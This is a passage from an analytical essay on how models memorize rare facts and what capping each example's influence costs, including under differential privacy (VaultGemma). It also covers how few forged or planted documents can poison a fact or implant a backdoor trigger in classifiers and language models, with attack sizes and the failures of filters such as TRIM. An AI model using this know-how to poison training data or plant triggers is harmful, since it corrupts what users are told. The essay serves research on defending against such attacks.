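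Larger models need a lower frequency, but they also train on more text. If a developer makes both the model and its training data ten times as large, the measured exponent of 1.15 implies that the number of mentions needed falls by only about 30%. If a model with 42 million parameters needs 30 mentions, a model with a trillion parameters, trained on proportionally more text, would need about six. With the exponent of 1.28 that the theory predicts, it would need about two. These estimates extend the trend over a factor of more than 20,000 in model size and don't account for forgetting, so they could easily be several times too low or too high. They suggest that the largest current models may be able to learn a fact from one or a few pages, though no published experiment has tested this with a known number of mentions.

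One document can also produce many exposures. Gu and colleagues note that developers often rephrase text from valuable sources and train on it repeatedly, because models struggle to learn facts from a single pass. If a developer rewrites an article in ten ways and trains on each version four times, the model gets 40 varied exposures to the article's claims, including any mistaken ones. An obscure Wikipedia article is much more likely to be repeated this way than a blog post that a quality filter would reject. The individual authors with the most influence over rare facts may therefore be those whose work developers trust enough to repeat.

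## What accuracy is lost when each example's influence is capped

A cap on how much any single training example can change a model's answers limits the influence of a genuine obituary as much as that of a forged one. Feldman's theory gives a minimum for the accuracy lost. In 2025, Google released a language model it had trained entirely under such a cap.

### The least a cap can cost

Suppose the rest of the data lets a learner predict a singleton's label with probability p at best. If no example's label memorization can exceed γ, training on the singleton adds at most γ to that probability. The learner therefore gets the singleton wrong with probability at least 1 − p − γ. Feldman combines this with his bound for noisy labels to get Corollary 4.6:

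average error ≥ opt + τ₁ × the sum over singletons of margin × (1 − p − γ)

As before, τ₁ is the expected frequency of a singleton, and the margin is 1 if labels are never wrong. The bound applies however a developer enforces the cap, whether by adding noise during training or by taking a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data.

Feldman works out three cases with Zipf frequencies, ten equally likely labels and a cap of 1/2. The other examples don't help predict a label, so p is 0.1 and the learner can correctly label at most 60% of singletons.

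| Subpopulations | Training examples | Share of queries that fall on singletons | Lowest possible error | Extra error from the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 3.7% | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 8.8% | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 7.8% | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

The extra error is at least 40% of the share of queries that fall on singletons, because the best learner would get all of those right and the capped learner misses at least 40% of them. If the rest of the data were enough to predict each singleton's label correctly at least half the time, the bound would allow a cap of 1/2 with no extra error.

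A cap of 1/2 loses 1.5 points of accuracy and offers little protection, since one forged page could still raise the probability of the forger's answer by 50 percentage points. A cap of 0.1 would be much safer, but it would double the losses in the table, because the learner could be right on at most 20% of singletons.

Feldman mentions uniform stability as a way to make predictions robust against poisoning. A learner with uniform stability γ is also memorization-limited with cap γ, so requiring uniform stability loses at least as much accuracy as capping memorization at γ.

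Uniform stability can reduce accuracy much more than the corollary suggests, because the corollary counts only singletons. Since k examples can raise the probability of an answer by at most kγ, a learner with γ = 0.1 and ten equally likely labels needs nine examples of a subpopulation before it can always label it correctly. With 5,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, the extra error over all subpopulations totals about 11 percentage points, compared with 3 for singletons alone. The error rate would rise from under 2% to about 13%.

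### Why small groups pay more

Feldman also considers a data set with 50,000 examples from one group and 10,000 from another, where each group has its own 5,000 subpopulations. With a cap of 1/2, the larger group loses 1.5 points of accuracy and the smaller one loses 3.5. The average loss over all queries, about 1.8 points, does not show this difference. The smaller group loses more because it has fewer examples per subpopulation, so a larger share of its queries fall on subpopulations that appear only once in the data.

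A group can also lose more accuracy because it is more varied. If two groups supply 50,000 examples each, but one has 25,000 subpopulations and the other 5,000, the more varied group loses about twice as much.

Members of the smaller group get more than twice as many extra mistakes per question as members of the larger group, and people notice the number of extra mistakes, not the relative increase. In relative terms the larger group seems to do worse, since its error rises by more than 80% and the smaller group's by only about 30%.

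Feldman suggests that developers could even out the loss of accuracy by setting a looser cap for groups that would otherwise lose more. The model would then be more accurate for those groups, but individual contributors could also change its answers for them more easily, because each would have more influence and a smaller group has fewer other contributors to outweigh a false claim.

### How many examples a fact needs

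Theorem 4.8 gives a similar bound for differential privacy. Feldman proves it for a very weak version, label-private prediction, which protects only the label of each example and only one answer at a time. For an obituary, this would mean that the page is public and only the birthday needs protection. Stronger versions of differential privacy include this one, so they cost at least as much. The learner's chance of giving a singleton's label is at most e^ε × p + δ, and so:

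average error ≥ opt + τ₁ × the sum over singletons of margin × (1 − e^ε × p − δ)

With ten equally likely labels, ε = ln 6 (about 1.8) lets the learner get up to 60% of singletons right, so the accuracy loss is the same as under a memorization cap of 1/2. For the schoolteacher's birthday, differential privacy is again much stricter than the memorization cap, since the same ε allows at most a 1.6% chance of getting the date right from one obituary.

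The theorem extends to facts that appear in several examples. Suppose ℓ pages give the schoolteacher's birthday. Replace the date on one page after another with a random date. Each replacement can lower the probability of the right answer by at most a factor of e^ε. After ℓ replacements, nothing in the data bears on the birthday any more, so the learner can only guess. Leaving out δ, this gives:

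chance of the right answer ≤ e^(ℓε) × p

At ε = 1 and with ten equally likely answers, a learner has at most a 27% chance of being right with one example and at most 74% with two. With a million possible answers, its chance is at most 44% with 13 examples, so it needs at least 14 to be right half the time. The table gives this minimum for other cases.

| Equally likely answers | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
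|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| 365 | 53 | 6 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 132 | 14 | 7 |

An attacker faces the same minimum. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) proved in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* that an attacker must change at least (1/ε) × ln r training examples to multiply their expected gain by r. If the gain is the probability that the model gives a forged answer, then raising it from one in a million to one half takes at least 14 examples at ε = 1. A smaller ε raises the minimum by the same factor for forged answers and true ones. The attacker may even have the easier task, because they can write the 14 pages themselves, while a true fact about an obscure person depends on 14 pages already existing.

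These numbers are minimums, and the number actually needed may be far higher. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on invented facts such as the capitals of fictional places. Each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times in every pass through the data, and the model made 15 passes. Without differential privacy, it learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 copies per pass, and at ε = 13 or less it learned none of the facts, even with 60 copies. The formula would have allowed a correct answer at ε = 13 with just two copies, even with a million possible answers. Ramesh and colleagues tested only five facts at each frequency, so the exact thresholds are uncertain, but the gap between 2 copies and more than 60 is too wide to be explained by the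 choice of facts.

### Why private training loses more than the guarantee requires

Developers usually train neural networks with differential privacy by changing how the network learns from each batch of examples:

1. For each example, compute the gradient, which gives the change to the model's weights that would most reduce its error on that example.
2. Shorten any gradient that exceeds a fixed length. This step, called clipping, limits how far one example can move the model.
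3. Add up the gradients, add random noise to hide what remains of any one example's effect, and update the weights.

Early private models were less accurate than ordinary ones, whether they were trained by capping each example's influence or by other methods. Feldman developed his theory partly to explain why. He cites results for a method in which models trained on separate parts of the data vote. Its accuracy was 98% on MNIST, compared with 99.2% for an ordinary model, and 82.7% on a dataset of photographed house numbers, compared with 92.8%.

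Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed that the losses fall mainly on under-represented groups. In one experiment, they cut the number of handwritten 8s in MNIST from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits alone. An ordinary network still recognized 97% of 8s, but a private one with an ε of about 6 recognized only 77%. For the digit 2, accuracy fell only from 99% to 98%. They also found similar patterns for darker-skinned faces, tweets in African-American English and less common classes of animals and plants.

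With 500 examples of the digit 8, a typical batch of 256 contained only two or three, so the network depended heavily on their gradients. Those gradients were also longer than the others because the network was still bad at 8s, so clipping shortened them more. Clipping without noise lowered accuracy on 8s only to 93%, so most of the loss in accuracy came from combining clipping with noise.

The guarantee did not require the 20-point loss on 8s. It allows 500 examples together to multiply a probability by up to e^(500ε), which at ε = 6 is effectively no limit, so better training methods might recover most of those points. But if a fact has only one source, no training method can learn it well and still satisfy a strict guarantee.

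### A language model trained with differential privacy

Google's VaultGemma has 1 billion parameters. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe it as the largest open model yet trained with differential privacy from the start. The guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion. It protects sequences of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words.

At ε = 2, one sequence can multiply the probability of an answer by at most about 7.4. A model that would otherwise guess the schoolteacher's birthday could be right at most about 2% of the time after training on one sequence that contains it. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, write that the model can generally supply facts that occur in many sequences, but if a fact occurs in only one, the model "essentially does not know that fact". The guarantee ensures this for birthdays,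 but not for a question with ten equally likely answers, which ε = 2 would still allow the model to get right up to 74% of the time.

In practice the noise probably keeps the influence of one sequence far below that limit. VaultGemma's 13 trillion training tokens make about 13 billion sequences. Each of its 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 of them, so the model trained on each sequence about four times. Those four clipped gradients can move the weights by at most four clipping lengths in any direction. The noise in any direction was about 0.61 clipping lengths per step, and random steps of that size add up to about 190 clipping lengths over the whole run. About 50 sequences would therefore have to push the weights in the same direction to match the noise. This estimate is crude because it treats all steps as the same size and ignores how later training corrects errors, but it suggests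 that the seven sequences in the table for a million possible answers would be far too few.

The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with the largest version of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The first row comes from Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues. The other rows come from Ramesh and colleagues, who had each model write encyclopedia articles and used another language model to check the articles' claims against Wikipedia.

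| | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions answered correctly | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Correct claims in articles on AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| Correct claims in articles on science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |
| Correct claims in articles on random topics | 22.0% | 26.6% | 17.6% |

VaultGemma lost more on trivia than on tests that depend less on specific facts. On multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, it scored 46%, close to Gemma 3's 49%. Guessing narrows the gap on multiple-choice tests, but it can't explain most of the difference between the social and trivia results. If random guessing gets a third of the social questions right, VaultGemma kept about 80% of Gemma 3's advantage over guessing, whereas it kept only 28% of Gemma 3's trivia score. This would be expected if capping influence mainly harms knowledge that appears in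 few places.

The science articles were all written after 2020, so GPT-2 XL can't have trained on them, while VaultGemma probably did. Yet the articles VaultGemma generated on these subjects were about as accurate as GPT-2 XL's.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of privacy. Gemma 3 has a newer design and training recipe than VaultGemma, which follows Gemma 2 in both. Gemma 2 2B trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma and got 49.4%, 50.3% and 28.7% of claims right on the three sets of articles, but it is twice as large. The automatic checker is also imperfect. In a related experiment, it often disagreed with human readers about whether the source supported a claim, although the readers also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles.

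That experiment used fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on new data. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics that mostly didn't exist when GPT-J was first trained. Without privacy, the share of correct claims on these topics rose from 32.9% to 37.7%. With ε = 16 it reached 33.8%, and with ε = 8 it was 31.6%, no better than before fine-tuning. Even with privacy, fine-tuning didn't noticeably damage what the model already knew.

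Models that fail to learn a fact under a cap usually give a wrong answer rather than no answer. Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. If the model can give the right birthday a probability of at most 2%, at least 98% must go to other responses. A developer could train the model to say it doesn't know, but they did not test this.

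### Protecting an example does not limit a contributor

VaultGemma's guarantee weakens when text appears in more than one sequence. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of passages from about a million randomly chosen training samples, and it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested 14,460 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, an open collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B.

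Nobody outside Google can check how often those passages appeared in VaultGemma's training data. But one of the completions was the second half of a cryptographic hash, a random-looking string of characters. A model could hardly work out the second half from the first, so VaultGemma had almost certainly memorized it. The guarantee covers only one sequence at a time, so this doesn't violate it.

Google's own data preparation could also multiply a contributor's influence. A long document fills several sequences, and the sampling could select the same document up to seven times, though for most sources it was fewer than three. Each copy counts as a separate unit, so the guarantee allows seven copies of a short document to multiply the probability of an answer by up to e^14, or about 1.2 million. A single obituary repeated that often could determine the model's answer without violating the guarantee.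 A contributor who writes many pages could have that much influence without any repetition.

Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, show how unequal protection becomes when contributors supply different amounts of data. In their collection of about 240,000 emails from the energy company Enron, the median sender wrote 2 emails and the most prolific wrote 5,049. If ε is 1 for each email, the median sender's emails can together multiply the probability of an outcome by at most about 7. For the most prolific sender, the limit is e^5,049, which is too large to provide any meaningful protection.

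The alternative, user-level differential privacy, treats all of a contributor's examples as one unit. *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025) describes two ways to achieve it, both of which start by limiting how many examples each contributor may supply. The first trains on individual examples as usual but adds enough extra noise to hide a contributor's whole set. The second selects contributors at random for each batch and limits the combined effect of each one's examples. In the version that Chua and colleagues tested, the training program averages a contributor's gradients and clips the average, so a hundred copies of a false claim from one contributor move the model no further in one step than a single copy could.

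Chua and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 125 million parameters and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. With up to ten emails per sender and extra noise to cover them all, perplexity on the Enron emails was 28.5 at ε = 8 and 35.2 at ε = 1, compared with 19.5 without noise. Limiting each sender to two emails raised it to 23.0 even without noise. On a collection of book summaries, where each book counted as one contributor, perplexity rose much less, from 25.6 to 27.3 at ε = 1. Perplexity is an average over all words, so these figures don't measure how many rare facts the models failed to learn.

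User-level protection is unlikely to scale easily to training a whole language model. According to Ganesh and Charles, it needs significantly more noise than example-level protection, and the problem gets worse as models grow. They applied it only to fine-tuning, partly because full training might require too much extra computation. Web text also often lacks a reliable record of who wrote it. Sinha and McKenna consider user-level protection the better choice where data map clearly to users, but judged protecting sequences more natural for VaultGemma's mixture of documents. Even where names are available, a forger can publish under several.

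If a developer could identify contributors, the minimums in the earlier table would apply to contributors instead of examples. At ε = 1, a model would need at least six independent sources to get the schoolteacher's birthday right half the time, however often each source repeated it. Rewriting the obituary ten ways would not help if all ten counted as the newspaper's.

What counts as one contributor would matter a great deal for large, reliable sources. Ganesh and Charles found that limiting each contributor to the median number of examples was effective for the method that trains on individual examples. For the Enron senders, that would be two emails. If each website counted as one contributor, this limit would discard nearly all of Wikipedia. Counting each Wikipedia author separately would keep far more of it, but an article about the schoolteacher by a single author would still count as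 one source.

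## Whether a learner can tell an honest rare example from a planted one

A developer who could remove only the forged pages would not need to limit the influence of honest ones. But pages about a rare fact may contain no sign of which are forged, and then no filter or training method can reliably separate them.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose one web page gives the schoolteacher's birthday as 4 May and another gives it as 5 May. In world 1, an honest author wrote the first page and a forger wrote the second. In world 2, the roles are reversed. Each page has exactly the same text in both worlds.

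The training data is identical in both worlds, so a learner gives each answer with the same probability in both. If it answers 4 May with probability q, it is right with probability q in world 1 and at most 1 − q in world 2, so in at least one world it is right no more than half the time. A larger model or a better training method doesn't change this.

A model that refused to answer when its sources conflict would never repeat the forged date, but a forger could make it withhold the true date by planting a single page.

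With more pages, the outcome depends on whether the honest ones outnumber the planted ones. Suppose ℓ honest pages give the right date and a forger can plant up to k pages. If ℓ is greater than k, a learner that follows the majority is always right. If not, the forger can plant exactly ℓ pages that all give the same wrong date. The data then look the same whichever date is right, so no rule can guarantee better than an even chance. If the forger plants more than ℓ such pages, the majority vote is wrong. Following the minority would not solve this, since one misprint could then override a hundred correct pages.

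Only one genuine page gives the schoolteacher's birthday, so a learner that follows the majority faces a tie if there is one forged page and picks the forged date if there are two. If the genuine page is missing from the training data, a single forged page is the learner's only source for the date.

### What could break the tie

The argument assumes that the two worlds are equally likely and that the forger can imitate everything the learner sees. Outside information can undermine either assumption. Suppose a developer knows from experience that forgers wrote 1% of the pages on the first site and 10% of those on the second. Given that exactly one of the two pages is a forgery, the odds in favour of the first are

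(0.99 × 0.10) : (0.01 × 0.90) = 11 : 1

The learner should then answer 4 May, and will be right about 92% of the time.

Wording, layout and an author's name are easy to copy, so they don't help a learner tell an honest example from a planted one. An archived version of the page from before anyone had a reason to lie is much harder to fake, and so is an entry in a civil registry. A site's accuracy on well-known facts is weaker evidence than it seems, because a forger can publish the correct birthdays of a thousand famous people along with one false birthday for a schoolteacher.

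In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion about backdoors, in which an attacker plants examples that teach a model to misclassify any input containing a certain signal, or trigger. They show that without information about the structure of the honest data, no detector can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature. They assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data, and their detector works well when that is true. A forged obituary would probably be one of the weakest features in a web-sized collection, so this assumption would not help find it.

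### Outvoting a subpopulation

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved a theorem along these lines in a simplified version of Feldman's model. It makes three assumptions:

- The data fall into s separate subpopulations, and the learner knows which examples belong to which.
- Every question has two possible answers.
- The learner is "locally dependent", which means that its answer for a subpopulation depends only on the labels in that subpopulation. It gives the majority label.

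Under these assumptions, for any data set of n examples, an attacker who adds at most n/s examples can change the learner's answer on some subpopulation with a probability of at least about one half. The smallest of the s subpopulations has at most n/s examples, since that is the average. The attacker adds a copy of each example in that subpopulation with the opposite label, and the learner can't tell which half is original. This only ties the vote, so the attacker needs one more example to be sure of winning.

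The average is a poor guide when some subpopulations are much rarer than others. If the smallest makes up a fraction α of all cases, Jagielski and colleagues calculate that fewer than 2αn planted examples are enough with probability at least 1 − e^(−αn/2). (The standard form of the bound they use gives a slightly weaker guarantee, 1 − e^(−αn/3).) With 1,000 examples and five subpopulations, the first result allows for an attack of 200 examples. If the smallest subpopulation makes up 1% of cases, the second result reduces this to 20.

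With a long tail, the attack needs even fewer planted examples. In the earlier Zipf example, with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, n/s is 1. About 37,000 of the subpopulations don't appear in the data, and a single planted example determines the learner's answer on any one of them.

Jagielski and colleagues point out two reasons the theorem might not apply to real systems. First, a learner may not treat each subpopulation separately. A model that can predict a heron's species from photos of other herons has evidence beyond the one or two photos that the attacker has to outnumber, though a person's birthday can't be predicted from other people's birthdays. Second, the theorem covers only automatic defences, and developers could also check the model against a varied set of examples that people have labelled carefully. But they would have to know which subpopulations an attacker might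 choose, and for the long tail that means checking millions of obscure facts by hand.

### How well the attack works on neural networks

To test the attack, Jagielski and colleagues divided image and text collections into 100 clusters of similar examples. Then they added mislabelled examples from one cluster at a time and measured the rise in error on new examples from that cluster. In the most striking case, they added 126 mislabelled images to 25,000 honest ones from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. Error on the targeted cluster rose by 74 percentage points.

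The table gives averages for the five clusters on which the attack worked best, with about one planted example for each honest example in the cluster. For CIFAR-10, the smaller model is a small network trained from scratch. For the other two collections, it is a large network of which the researchers trained only the last part. The larger models are large networks that they retrained in full.

| Task | Rise in error on the cluster, smaller model | Rise in error on the cluster, larger model | Rise in error elsewhere, larger model |
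|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photos (CIFAR-10) | 32.7 points | 61.6 points | 1.3 points |
| Gender from photos of faces (UTKFace) | 13.2 points | 38.5 points | 2.9 points |
| Positive or negative film reviews (IMDB) | 2.9 points | 12.9 points | 0.5 points |

The attack damaged the targeted clusters far more than anything else, as expected if networks classify partly by subpopulation. Film reviews were the hardest to attack, perhaps because a model can classify an unusual review using words it has learned from thousands of others. No cluster's accuracy fell to zero, even with two planted examples for each honest one.

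These are the best results out of many clusters, so a typical cluster would see a smaller rise in error. The attacker also had an advantage, because the clusters came from a network of the same design as the target. When Jagielski and colleagues used a different network to find clusters in CIFAR-10, the largest rise in error was about 17 points. The experiments support the idea that an attacker can outvote a group, but the clusters had 100 or more images, so the experiments don't measure what one planted example does to a group of one.

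Existing filters gave unreliable protection. TRIM repeatedly drops the examples that the model fits worst. On the face photos, it removed the whole 48-point rise in error on one cluster, but on another the rise grew from 24 points to 26. Jagielski and colleagues use an artificial group of 20 honest examples and 30 planted ones to illustrate how TRIM can fail. Because the planted examples are the majority, the model fits them better, and TRIM throws out the honest ones. Another filter, activation clustering, looks for unusual groups in a network's internal representations. It found every planted face photo, but it removed a quarter of the training set in the process, and the rise in error fell only from 22 points to 19.

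A group's vulnerability depends on more than its number of honest examples. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, measured how many planted examples it took to make a linear classifier misclassify half of a group, and found that the number varied widely between groups. The easiest targets were groups that a classifier could get wrong while still fitting the honest data almost as well as before. Small groups often meet this condition, but so can a larger group close to the boundary between two classes.

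### The lethal dose

The theorem about subpopulations applies only to learners that decide by local vote. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) conjectures a more general limit. If even the most data-efficient learner needs n honest examples to answer a certain question accurately, then no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. Enough poisoning reduces the learner to guessing. The conjecture assumes an attacker who knows what the honest data look like and can remove examples as well as add them.

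Wang and colleagues prove the rule for a task they call instance memorization. It resembles Feldman's model with unrelated labels, except that all m inputs are equally common.

Suppose there are 10,000 people and 365 possible birthdays. A learner needs about 6,900 pages to have an even chance of having seen a given person, and so of knowing that person's birthday. A collection of 50,000 pages is about 7 times that size (N/n ≈ 7) and has an average of 5 pages per person (N/m = 5). The attack in the proof deletes every page about the person, which takes 5 deletions on average, so the lethal dose is roughly the number of honest copies. Most forgers can't delete other people's pages, but they can succeed by adding about as many, since five forged pages tie the vote and six win it. For a fact with one source, the dose is one or two pages.

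The inverse relation follows from a general version of the two-world argument. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that two worlds assign to any set of examples. Wang and colleagues prove that a learner needs on the order of 1/δ examples to tell the worlds apart, and that an attacker can make N examples from one world look exactly like examples from the other by changing δN of them on average. If one page in 10,000 is about the schoolteacher, and the worlds differ only in the birthday those pages give, then δ is 1/10,000. A learner needs about 10,000 pages to tell which world it is in, and an attacker has to change about one page in 10,000 to deceive it.

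Wang and colleagues also prove results for two other tasks. In one, the learner knows which examples belong together and has to find the right name for each group. In the other, each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points. This second task shows that a question can be easy to poison because it is ambiguous, even if it isn't rare. In a case with ten classes and 50,000 examples, let 1 unit be the spread of a class. Ignoring constants, an attack takes up to about 3,400 poisoned examples if the point is 2 units closer to the centre of its own class than to the next nearest centre, but about 400 are enough if it is only 0.2 units closer.

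For other tasks, the rule remains a conjecture, and it can't hold with the same constant for every task in which honest sources disagree. Suppose 51% of honest reviews recommend a hotel. A majority vote of about 1,100 reviews will pick the more common verdict three times out of four, so with a million reviews, N/n is about 900. But the million reviews split roughly 510,000 to 490,000, so an attacker would have to change about 10,000 of them to produce a tie. The closer the honest split is to even, the further off the rule is. The problem is smaller for facts like birthdays, where most honest sources agree.

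### Why data-efficient learners can be harder to poison

If the conjecture is right, a learner that needs fewer examples can tolerate more poisoned ones, because N/n rises as n falls. Wang and colleagues tested this with a defence in which networks trained on separate parts of the data vote on each answer. They made the networks more data-efficient by training them on automatically altered copies of the images. On CIFAR-10, the networks then needed half as much data to reach the same accuracy, and the defence could provably withstand roughly twice as many poisoned examples. On a collection of traffic signs, they needed only a quarter to a third as much data, and the defence could provably withstand more than three times as many poisoned examples.

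This result suggests that more capable models are not necessarily easier to steer. Suppose 50 honest pages give a politician's birthday. If a model needs five mentions to learn a date, the pages can supply ten separate voters with five pages each, and the true date keeps a majority even if four voters are spoiled. If a model can learn from one mention, the pages can supply 50 voters, and the true date keeps a majority even if 24 are spoiled.

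The schoolteacher's single obituary mentions the date only once, however efficient the model is. A model that needs five mentions to learn a date will learn neither a true one nor a forged one from it, while a model that needs one mention will learn whichever date it gives. Greater efficiency therefore makes it easier to plant a false version of a fact that has one source. It could also make this harder for facts with many sources, but only if developers train the model to use the extra efficiency for protection. For unrelated facts such as birthdays, the number of training examples, n, can't fall below roughly the number of people, however efficient the learner is.

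### Spare capacity and backdoors

A forged birthday conflicts with the true one if both are in the training data. A backdoor avoids this conflict because honest examples almost never contain its trigger. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) gives the example of a spammer who adds an invisible mark to spam emails and gets them into a filter's training data with the label "not spam". The filter still sorts ordinary email correctly, so nobody notices a problem, but it lets through any message with the mark.

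Manoj and Blum define memorization capacity as the number of separate sets of unusual inputs that a type of classifier can label in any way while still labeling practically all ordinary inputs correctly. They prove that a backdoor is possible if this capacity is at least one for the inputs the attacker's triggers can produce, and impossible if it is zero. A capacity of five would allow five backdoors at once.

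Some linear classifiers have spare capacity that a backdoor can use, and others don't. Suppose images have 1,000 dimensions but ordinary images vary in only 50 of them. Ordinary data don't determine what the classifier does in the other 950, so its spare capacity is at least 950, and an attacker can use a faint pattern in one of them as a trigger. With enough spare dimensions, a random pattern works, so the attacker doesn't need to know what ordinary images look like. But if ordinary data fill the whole space of possible inputs and that space has a simple convex shape, a linear classifier has no spare capacity and no backdoor can work.

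The number of planted examples an attacker needs depends on how complex the classifier is and how reliably the trigger has to work, not on the amount of honest data. The planted share of a large dataset can therefore be tiny.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that there are two classes, that some available classifier is right on all ordinary data, and that the learner picks a classifier that fits its training data as well as possible, planted examples included. A learner with a suitable limit on its classifier may be unable to fit the planted examples, which is a sign that something is wrong with the data. Manoj and Blum also prove that a learner that knows which triggers are possible can, with enough data, either learn a classifier that resists them or reject the training set as corrupt. That knowledge is outside information, like the information used to decide between two birthdays.

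Manoj and Blum note that the memorization they study differs from the long-tail kind. It involves inputs that never occur in ordinary use, whereas people do occasionally ask about the schoolteacher. A model could in principle have just enough capacity for every rare fact and none left for a trigger. But developers can't know in advance how much capacity the rare facts will take, and a model with room for millions of them probably has room for a trigger too.

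### Control over one answer and control over many

Controlling a model's answer about one schoolteacher doesn't give someone control over its answer about Einstein. In a learner that decides by local vote, changing a larger share of answers takes correspondingly more planted examples. The table shows the numbers for the Zipf case with 50,000 honest examples.

| Honest examples of the targeted subpopulation | Planted examples needed to win | Share of queries affected |
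|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 in 220,000 on average |
| 1 | 2 | 1 in 106,000 on average |
| About 490 (the ninth most common) | About 490 | 1 in 103 |

Rare subpopulations take by far the fewest planted examples to capture, but each accounts for very few queries. Per planted example, an attacker affects about four times as many queries by targeting the common subpopulation. Long-tail poisoning therefore suits someone who cares about a particular answer, such as a company with one obscure product, but it is an inefficient way to make a model worse in general.

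An attacker who knows which question is coming can use two planted examples to decide the answer on any subpopulation with at most one honest example. These subpopulations account for about 25% of queries, but controlling the answers on all of them at once would take about 54,000 planted examples, more than the entire honest data set.

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) analyses this one-at-a-time setting, in which the attacker sees the question first and can then replace a fraction η of the training data. It proves that when some available rule is right on everything, the lowest error any learner can guarantee is proportional to dη, where d is the VC dimension, roughly the largest number of cases whose answers can vary independently. For example, if d unrelated facts each make up a fraction η of the data, the attacker can replace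 every example of whichever fact is queried, and together the facts account for dη of all queries. With 1,000 such facts and one example in 100,000 open to attack, that is 1% of queries, ignoring constants.

Their learner can also certify all but about that share of its answers, guaranteeing that each would stay the same whichever ηn examples an attacker replaced. It can't identify the planted examples, and a certified answer may be wrong for other reasons. But a developer could use such certificates to find answers that depend on too few sources. For a large neural network, d is so big that the general formula gives no useful limit.

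Attackers can do more damage when honest sources disagree. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, proved that the extra error then grows roughly as √(dη), so the 1% in the example becomes 10%. If honest guests are almost evenly divided about a hotel, a few planted reviews can tip the balance. A strict majority vote is especially fragile because changing one review can flip its answer. The best learner answers partly at random, with probabilities that each planted review changes only slightly. The bound assumes that reviews of other hotels contain no information about this one. If they do, the learner can also use those reviews, which the attacker hasn't touched.

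In learners that don't decide by subpopulation, a small amount of poison can do widespread damage. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared attacks meant to raise a linear classifier's overall error. The attackers knew everything about the training process and could add 3% to the training data. Error rose by less than 4 percentage points when the classifier had to tell handwritten 6s from 9s or 1s from 7s, but by more than 30 when it had to recognize spam in the Enron emails. Suya and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how far apart the classes are, how widely each one is spread and how extreme the planted examples can be. A linear classifier uses a single boundary for all inputs, so planted examples that move it can change decisions about inputs that look nothing like them.

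Suya and colleagues also caution that the lethal dose may overstate the power of attackers who want to cause general damage and can only add examples. The lethal dose is the number of planted examples that makes a learner fail on one chosen question, and the same examples may not work on many questions at once.

Neural networks seem to lie somewhere between a local vote and a single boundary. In the experiments on clusters, error elsewhere rose by at most about 3 points on average, which suggests that most of the effect stayed local. But those experiments measured classification errors, so they are weak evidence about a chatbot's general conduct, such as whether it flatters users or refuses dangerous requests. Such conduct presumably depends on examples from thousands of subpopulations, so an attacker with strong influence over one rare fact would not be able to control it. Only experiments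 that poison large language models can test this directly.

Triggers are the main exception. An attacker who can choose the model's input as well as some of its training data can make a rare case come up whenever it helps them. The spammer can put the invisible mark in every message they send, even though hardly any ordinary email contains it.

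## Whether larger models give a few documents more influence

Recent poisoning experiments suggest that a few hundred planted documents can have about the same effect on a model with 13 billion parameters as on one with 600 million, even when the larger model is trained on more text. If the documents' influence depended on their share of the training data, the larger model would be harder to steer. Earlier experiments assumed an attacker who controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would take about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

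### The same number of documents at every size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, which a well-known estimate suggests is the best use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training text at random positions and ran every combination three times. The documents taught the models a backdoor, which made them write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

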